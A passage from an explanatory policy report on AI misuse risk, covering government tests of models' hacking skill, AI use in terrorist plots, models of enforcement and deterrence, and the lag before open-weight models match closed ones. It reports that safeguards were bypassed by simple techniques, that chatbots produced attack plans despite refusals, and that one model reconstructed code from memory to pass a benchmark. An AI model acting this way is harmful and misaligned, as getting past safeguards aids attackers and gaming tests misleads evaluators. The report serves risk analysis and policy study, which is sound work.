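The last of these means that the runs do not show whether the models could have got in from outside. A real security team would also have had most of a day to spot a typical attack. The network was unusual in that it was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks, did not rely on cloud services. Taking over a company's research computers also falls far short of causing a blackout.

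Other limits of the tests suggest that they may understate the danger. Zorz notes that AISI expects the models could do better with better software around them, a larger budget or human guidance, and that it did not measure how much they would help a skilled attacker. A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000 in model use, which a successful ransomware gang could easily afford. A gang needs only a few victims, so the attempts could be worthwhile even if a good security team stopped most of them.

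The closest evidence on power grids comes from AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, a computer system that runs heavy machinery. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Tests on real products show clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes trials in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the tasks Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Even so, OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical", its highest level of concern for hacking skill, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level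 by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that ability directly, except that its defences have weaknesses.

### AI in real plots and attacks

Outside the laboratory, people have mostly used AI to help with familiar kinds of violence. Tech Against Terrorism is a London non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. A narrower count by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026) found at least eleven terrorist and extremist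 plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

Neither count shows how many attacks would have failed or never happened without AI. In a death "linked" to AI, a chatbot may have supplied vital advice, or the killer may merely have consulted it. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates in May 2025 after writing a manifesto with help from ChatGPT. The manifesto did not make him any more able to carry out the stabbing. AI may have mattered more in New Delhi, where a bomb exploded at the Red Fort in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. It is unclear whether the group could have built the bomb anyway. Outsiders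 often cannot tell, because security agencies rarely release the details.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes how plotters used AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of the attack they were planning, and to get advice adapted to their situation.

The best evidence that AI makes an armed group more effective comes from Nigeria. Members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told researchers from Cambridge University that they used several chatbots to plan attacks, design explosive devices and repair weapons. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. Fighters who attack repeatedly can judge better than a lone teenager whether the advice works, although they may also have reason to boast.

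Many terrorism researchers doubt that such help changes much. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that a would-be attacker can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI. He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but does not think AI will make them more successful or necessarily more numerous. If he is right, much of the apparent surge reflects terrorists using chatbots for the same reasons other people do.

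Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will find most of the information, but argues that AI lets people with little time or ability get further and faster, and that a bomb-making coach is different from a bomb-making manual. His organisation's test of 27 models found that about a third of their answers gave an attacker useful help beyond an easy web search, but it didn't measure what plotters achieve with that help. Active Site's trial is the closest thing to a test of the coaching argument. Novices with an AI coach got further than those without one, but no more of them finished.

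The objection that dangerous information is already available is strongest for ordinary explosives, where instructions have circulated for decades, but it is weak for the most serious cyberattacks. Nobody had planted a route into Zero Energy, so a search could not have found instructions for finding one, and the models had to find one themselves.

Sceptics also point out that terrorists prefer simple methods. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke describe, but he killed by driving a truck into a crowd. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the terrorist threat was persistent but not fundamentally transformed. Most of those reports date from 2025, before this year's leap in AI capability. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial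 Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expects AI to make planning and propaganda easier without suddenly transforming terrorism.

This is a good reason to expect few attempts at a biological attack. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since criminals who want money will use a complicated method if it pays. It also doesn't refute Righetti's estimate, which already assumes that even among trained biologists, fewer than one in a million would attempt a biological attack in a given year. Attackers may also prefer simple methods partly because difficult ones fail, and that would change if AI made the difficult ones easier.

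Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with an engineered virus, but that is weak evidence for either side. If the chance of such an epidemic were 0.15% a year, the chance of a decade without one would be about 98.5%. At 1% a year, it would still be about 90%. So a sevenfold increase in the risk would probably go unnoticed for many years.

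## Why the enforcement gap may widen as AI improves

A few years without a catastrophic attack are poor evidence that prevention works. A better test is the enforcement gap, which is the difference between the share of dangerous attempts that society has to stop and the share it does stop.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose dangerous attempts would cause an expected yearly harm of B if nobody stopped them, and society will tolerate a yearly harm of T. If all attempts are equally dangerous, stopping a share r of them leaves a harm of B × (1 − r). This is no more than T only if r is at least 1 − T/B.

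The share that society actually stops is v × q. Here v is the share of dangerous attempts visible to someone able to act, such as an AI provider that receives the attacker's requests, and q is the share of visible attempts that this someone stops. Noticing, identifying and responding all count towards q, because a provider can receive a request without noticing that it is dangerous. The gap is therefore:

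enforcement gap = (1 − T/B) − (v × q)

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates. As AI improves between the two columns, each attempt becomes twice as likely to succeed and does five times as much harm when it succeeds, so B rises tenfold. More attackers also move to private machines, so v falls even though the monitoring itself gets no worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B: expected yearly harm without controls | 100 | 1,000 |
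| T: harm tolerated | 10 | 10 |
| v: share of attempts visible | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| q: share of visible attempts stopped | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Required rate | 90% | 99% |
| Achieved rate | 81% | 45% |
| Enforcement gap | 9 points | 54 points |
| Expected harm remaining | 19 | 550 |

Later barriers, such as a hospital's own defences, would have to reduce the remaining harm to 10. That means stopping about half of it at first and about 98% of it afterwards.

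If only B had risen, the gap would have doubled to 18 points and the remaining harm would have been 190. If only v had fallen, the gap would have been 45 points, but the remaining harm would have been just 55. The gap in percentage points can therefore be misleading. A nine-point rise in the required rate, from 90% to 99%, reduces the share of attempts that society can miss from one in ten to one in a hundred.

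Better monitoring cannot close the gap in this example, because q cannot exceed 1 and so v × q cannot exceed v. If v is 0.5, a provider that caught every dangerous request it received would still stop only half of all attempts, and the remaining harm would fall from 550 to 500.

Here v measures the visibility of dangerous attempts, not of AI use in general. It could be low even if outsiders could see 95% of all use, because attackers who expect a service to catch them can run AI on a private machine instead. Strict monitoring can therefore backfire. If a provider raised q from 0.9 to 1 and this drove away enough attackers to lower v from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of dangerous attempts stopped would fall from 81% to 70%.

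Many attackers still use services that can monitor them. The espionage group that attacked drone makers used Claude, and the Tumbler Ridge killer returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Some people don't think about monitoring, and others want the strongest model, which is usually closed. But an attacker has less reason to risk detection once an open-weight model is capable enough for the task.

A q of 0.9 may also be too high. In November 2026, as Juelich notes, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. The models' refusals did not stop these requests, though a provider might still catch such a user later by reviewing the account.

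The calculation also assumes that hidden attempts are no more dangerous than visible ones. If careful attackers are better at both hiding and attacking, stopping 45% of attempts prevents less than 45% of the harm.

### Estimating harm that has not happened yet

B is hard to estimate for the most serious misuses. Insurers often break yearly losses into the number of events and the cost of each. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same approach but points out that it requires knowing what could go wrong. Some possible AI catastrophes have never happened, and nobody has imagined others. An estimate based only on past events would put expected deaths from engineered epidemics at zero.

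*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have one team write detailed scenarios for the most severe AI risks and have insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. A 2024 questionnaire asked what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The AI estimates would still be guesses, but other people could check the assumptions behind them. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to restrain exaggerated fears, because an implausible scenario is harder to believe once someone has to spell it out.

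Righetti's estimates for biological attacks by individuals and very small groups illustrate the effect of a rise in B. In these estimates, AI coaching raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If society tolerated 200 deaths a year, an illustrative figure, the required rate would rise from 90% to 98.6%. Righetti already assumes that others would catch or stop one to two thirds of the people able to carry out such an attack, so new measures would have to achieve the 98.6% rate against the rest.

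T is a political choice, and an average does not capture everything people care about. A disease that kills 25,000 people every year and an attack that kills 2.5 million once a century have the same expected yearly death toll. A government could reasonably do far more to prevent the attack, since so many deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and disrupt public order. The government would then set a lower T for the attack, which would raise the required rate.

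### Five premises and their weak points

The illustration shows how the gap could widen, not that it will. The argument that it will widen has five premises:

1. More capable AI increases the harm that an attacker can do.
2. Dangerous capabilities become cheap and spread.
3. More AI use moves to places where outsiders cannot see it.
4. Some people want to cause mass harm.
5. Defences do not improve fast enough to compensate.

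**Capability and harm.** Sceptics accept that models are improving but doubt that attackers' results improve with them, and neither Active Site's trial nor the plots so far prove them wrong. But terrorists have gained a great deal from general technology before. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy, traces modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite in 1867 and to the telegraph and faster printing. A century later, air travel gave terrorists spectacular new targets and television gave them an audience. For cyberattacks, there is direct evidence that better models improve results, since GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly took over a test network that an older model could never take over.

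*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) warned that capabilities would be hard to contain and that their spread would let people get around safeguards. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. It also points out that models may reach a size below which they lose ability, in which case the most dangerous capabilities might stay in large data centres. However, an attacker needs only a model good enough for a particular attack.

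**Unseen use.** The growth of open-weight models is weaker evidence for this premise than it looks, because hosting companies can see much of their traffic. But v depends on where the dangerous users go, and they have more ways to hide than they used to. For example, Kembery notes that regulators who look for very large training runs will miss small models. Nobody knows how many attackers take advantage of this.

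**People who want mass harm.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. There are surely not many, but a few may be enough. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. If 100 million people had a dangerous capability and one in a million wanted to use it, there would be 100 potential attackers.

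Even so, it matters how rare such people are. Halving the number of attempts halves B. Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk of civilisation's collapse by much less than half, perhaps by 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a collapse would take one attacker or thousands, and halving their number prevents it only if there were enough attackers to cause it before and too few afterwards. For attacks that kill thousands or millions without destroying civilisation, half as many attempts would mean about half as many deaths.

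The premise about defence is the easiest to dispute, because defenders gain from AI too. As Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023, AI that finds software flaws could help defenders more than attackers if defenders fix the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Supporters of open-weight models similarly argue that wide access lets more researchers examine systems and work together to find their vulnerabilities.

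Better defences lower B because fewer attempts succeed. If defenders in the illustration kept the chance of success from doubling, B would be 500 and the remaining harm would be 275, half of 550 but still far above 10. For an achieved rate of 45% to be enough, they would have to lower B to about 18, less than a fifth of its level before AI improved.

They might manage that for a well-run bank. It is harder for a hospital with old machines and a small technical staff, since finding a flaw does not help until someone installs the fix. Biological defence is slower still, because people have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then give it to millions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges the case for shared defence but concludes that open-weight models favour attackers.

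The gap is therefore likely to widen first for cyberattacks on poorly maintained systems, where models can already do much of the attacker's work. Whether it widens for biological attacks depends mainly on whether better models start to make attackers more successful at laboratory work.

### When the threat of punishment works

Governments can also reduce the number of attempts by threatening to punish offenders afterwards. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how this works in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh costs and benefits as other people do. In the simplest version of his model, someone commits a crime if:

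expected gain > probability of punishment × severity of punishment

A one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine will not deter a thief who expects to gain $1,000, because the expected cost is $500. If the chance rises to three in ten, or the fine to $15,000, the expected cost becomes $1,500 and the theft is no longer worthwhile. Becker concluded that governments could save money on policing by imposing larger fines, since a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one.

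AI makes deterrence harder by reducing the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of earning a gang $1 million, which makes its expected revenue $10,000. If the gang has to pay a specialist $20,000 to attempt it, the attack loses money on average. But if a model can do the work for $168, the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's test, the gang makes about $9,800 on average, and the attack is worth attempting unless the gang considers the expected punishment worse than losing that amount.

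The threat of prison could still deter that gang. It fails against attackers who plan to die, expect to stay anonymous or have a government's protection, because even a life sentence deters little when the chance of serving it is near zero. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if every attacker were certain to get caught, because some people would attack anyway.

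Punishment also has an upper limit. A person who kills a million people can serve only one life sentence, so the threat of punishment stops growing long before the possible harm does.

Private use of AI also weakens deterrence of people who do fear prison, because they leave fewer records and are less likely to be punished. More of them may then attempt misuse, in which case B rises as v falls. The illustration keeps the number of attempts constant, so it may understate the harm from losing visibility.

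Becker's model applies much better to the companies that attackers depend on than to the attackers themselves. A cloud company or a seller of laboratory supplies has a known address and wants to stay in business, so the threat of a fine can persuade it to check its customers. Those checks can stop an attacker whom no punishment would deter.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If punishment cannot deter the most dangerous people, someone has to stop them before they act. Bostrom examines how far a society might have to go to do this reliably.

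Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In his main example, scientists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that this was so.

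The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world governs itself very differently. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

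- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would accept or seek mass destruction.

Bostrom doesn't try to prove the hypothesis, but he considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

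He describes several kinds of vulnerability, including some in which governments or ordinary consumers do the damage. AI misuse by individuals belongs to the kind in which mass destruction becomes too easy. The danger depends on how destructive an attack is as well as how easy it is. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions.

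Bostrom thinks stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and disastrous in itself, though he favours slowing especially dangerous research and speeding up protective work. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions whether continued development has to be assumed. Bostrom also doubts that anyone could change people's motives enough, since one remaining attacker might be too many. He concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing for individuals and strong global governance for states.

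His most extreme example of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officials to suspicious behaviour, and they can question the wearer or send the police. Such a system would push v close to 1. It would even cover private use of AI, because the authorities could see what people typed and read on their screens without breaking any encryption.

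Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system could be fatal, because a dangerous discovery might spread within days or hours, while the system would take years to build. He suggests that a government could build one in advance and use little of it until an emergency. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper gives a reason for mass surveillance but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger.

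Abuse of power is the most obvious of those reasons, and Bostrom discusses it himself. A government could use the system to suppress a rebellion, or a majority could use it to force its views on everyone else. A system on standby would pose much of the same danger, because a future government could turn it on. Bostrom suggests designs that reveal only the necessary information and work only if several independent bodies agree. These designs would help against a single corrupt official, but a government strong enough to run the system might also be strong enough to replace those bodies.

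Errors would be a serious problem even with honest officials. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people plan a catastrophic attack in a given year, and that the system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 990 plotters and 8 million innocent people, or about 8,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of several cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about one person in 80,000 each year. Officials could clear many of the innocent with more checks, but there might not be time for those checks in an emergency.

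Surveillance faces practical obstacles too. Bostrom acknowledges that it only works if preparations for an attack are observable, take long enough for police to intervene and look different from legitimate behaviour. Much dangerous use of AI looks legitimate, since an attacker may ask the same question about a virus as a medical student. The system would also have to cover nearly every country, because a pathogen released in one could spread to all the others. Bostrom proposes a form of global governance that could compel states to take part, but he admits that decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament.

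The gap can widen without making the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. His threshold of 15% of the world's population would now mean more than 1.2 billion deaths, while Righetti's central estimate for an engineered epidemic is 2.5 million. An epidemic of that size would be a catastrophe and justify strong precautions, but not necessarily the constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring some biological laboratories more closely and having a few supervised companies make DNA to order.

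### Predictions about the first major attack

Stephen Casper and colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with the Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. The paper makes the argument easier to test because it contains nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical means may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what could have caused it. Casper and colleagues look for specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments.

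In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds to define a critical risk or incident. Casper said the likely forms of attack are not too difficult to predict, and named the biological, chemical and cyber risks that most concern AI companies and government institutes. He also expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

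If the first attack in which AI played a major part used an ordinary bomb or a truck, that would support the terrorism researchers who expect attackers to keep using simple methods. If it used a cyber, biological or chemical weapon, and the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, that would be evidence that low visibility is a serious problem. If the attacker used a closed service for such an attack, the provider could have seen the requests, so low visibility would not explain the failure to stop it.

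Casper's expectation about the model is broad, because it covers every open-weight model and any closed model with poor safeguards. After a successful attack, many people would call the model's safeguards poor, regardless of what they thought before. A fair test would require independent experts to rate each model's safeguards in advance.

A year without a major attack would not show that the gap is closing or disprove a prediction about how the first one will happen. Smaller, more frequent crimes could provide earlier evidence. If the share of AI-assisted attacks that investigators traced to closed services fell each year, that would suggest that v was falling. But investigators may never learn that an attack involved AI if the attacker used a private machine.

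## The delay before a dangerous capability becomes widely available

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose provider can refuse requests and ban users. Those controls matter much less once an open-weight model can do the same things. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay the "adaptation buffer". It starts when defenders learn of the capability or gain it themselves, and ends when almost anyone can use it without safeguards. While few attackers have the capability, software companies can fix flaws and hospitals can replace old machines.

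### Toner's case for using the time

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she disagrees with those who conclude that the only answer is nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed such an effort, which would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and build in safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers.

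Toner's main objection is that any given capability keeps getting cheaper. Export controls on chips can limit how many companies build the giant computing clusters that frontier models need. But a model that can help a novice attack a power grid stays dangerous long after better models exist, and within a couple of years it may run on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A government that tried to contain an AI capability permanently would likewise have to watch more and more people, and would still miss a growing number of them.

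Toner would instead use the buffer to prepare for the capability's spread. Her suggestions include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, building the newest models' skills into defensive software, and stockpiling protective equipment for epidemics, though she calls them a sketch by a non-expert. In the enforcement gap, these measures reduce B (the harm that unstopped attempts would cause) before v (the visible share of attempts) falls.

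Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model closed for longer, which Toner supports. Researchers can also make it start sooner by predicting a capability before it exists, so that preparation can begin. In 2025 Toner thought it was already possible to forecast clearly that models would help novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that threat had begun. Active Site's trial that summer found that models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory, which suggests that the buffer had not yet ended.

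The buffer may still be too short, as Toner concedes. Several new threats could arrive at once, or infrastructure companies could prove very hard to reform. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, giving defenders no warning. Papadatos, of SaferAI, told The Next Web that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as ransomware crews do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more hopeful because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, though only where somebody has installed it.

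A short buffer strengthens the case for longer delays where preparation is slow, as with vaccines. It does not make permanent controls more workable, because the falling costs that shorten the buffer would also undermine the controls.

### Why capabilities get cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why the cost of training a model to a given level falls. Better chips lower the price of computing power, and better algorithms reduce how much of it a developer needs. The falling cost has an "access effect", meaning more developers can afford that level, and a "performance effect", meaning every developer gets a better model for the same money.

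Suppose that a certain level of hacking skill costs $100 million to reach, and that the cost falls fourfold every year, roughly the rate in the projection Kembery cites. After one year, a competitor can reach the same level for $25 million, and after five years for about $100,000. But after one year, the original developer can also spend $100 million to train a model that would previously have cost $400 million. The richest companies therefore stay ahead, while capabilities that only they had spread to everyone else.

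Because those companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, they can warn others about it. Defenders may also be able to use stronger models than attackers have. Toner expects this to work in some cases but sees it as only one part of preparing for the capability to spread.

### Open release, distillation and theft

Once several developers can build a capable model, one of them may publish its weights. Axios reported that Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The reporters Baptista and Chen write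 that Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which can be cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers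 distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

GLM-5.3 gives some support to the second view. Z.ai trained the model directly on hacking tasks, and the AI newsletter Interconnects, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), says the simplest explanation for the model's performance is the company's skill and long experience. Z.ai could also have learned from American models.

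People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. In April 2026 a White House memorandum claimed that distilled models appear comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skill of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. If the White House is right, benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

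A thief who steals a frontier model's weights has the model immediately. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that thieves could also use stolen software to build more powerful systems, and that AI companies would need years of concerted effort to protect that software from the most capable attackers. A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret, so theft would not necessarily end the delay for everyone else. The delay would end for everyone if the model leaked onto the internet, as Meta's Llama did.

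### Measurements of the lag

Researchers can measure the buffer only indirectly, by comparing the release dates of closed and open-weight models that perform equally well. AISI, Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have made such comparisons.

| Published | Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
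| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, leading open models of spring 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
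| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

For its July estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little security experience, and the hardest required an expert with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a small simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to defeat. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of hacking skill. The range of four to seven months therefore describes only the best open-weight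 model, and others are further behind.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This method favors open-weight models because it counts a model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

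The choice of rule alone therefore makes a two-month difference. The lag also depends on the length of the tasks, as AISI's results show, and on when it is measured, because it shrinks whenever a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one. Epoch's figures show open-weight models further behind in hacking than in general capability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

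Some tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Memory can also distort results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model reconstructed the original code from memory, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also do this, so the effect on the lag is unclear. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

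All of these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The measured lag is five months, but the true lag is eight. Defenders gain the extra three months only if the company tells them about the model in January. Clymer and colleagues argue that governments' time to prepare likewise depends on when companies disclose a capability. They found that in 2025 the British and American institutes had no mechanism for tracking the models that companies used internally.

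The hacking figures also cannot show how long the delay would last for biology, and nobody appears to have measured it there in the same way.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a powerful model, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights for anyone to download by 27 July. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model that month and published their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

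One test used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is given a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A full exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models wrote full exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 wrote none. Kimi K3 still made more partial progress than the older GLM-5.2, scoring 32% compared with 24%.

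The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But in one run, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The true chance could be quite different, since the institutes saw only one success. The network also had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it.

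Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal would therefore get less help from the public American models than the scores suggest, but could use Kimi K3's full ability.

Moonshot was well behind in July, but in October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched June's Claude Mythos 5, and in November it released the weights. AISI concluded that the gap with closed models had "broadly held", because those models had also improved.

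### Claude Mythos Preview and its open-weight equals

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. If open-weight models lag by the four to seven months that AISI reports, one that matches Mythos Preview would appear between 7 August and 7 November 2026. With the longer lag of 2025, six to ten months, it would appear between 7 October 2026 and 7 February 2027.

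GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, less than five months after the announcement. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks Irregular gave it.

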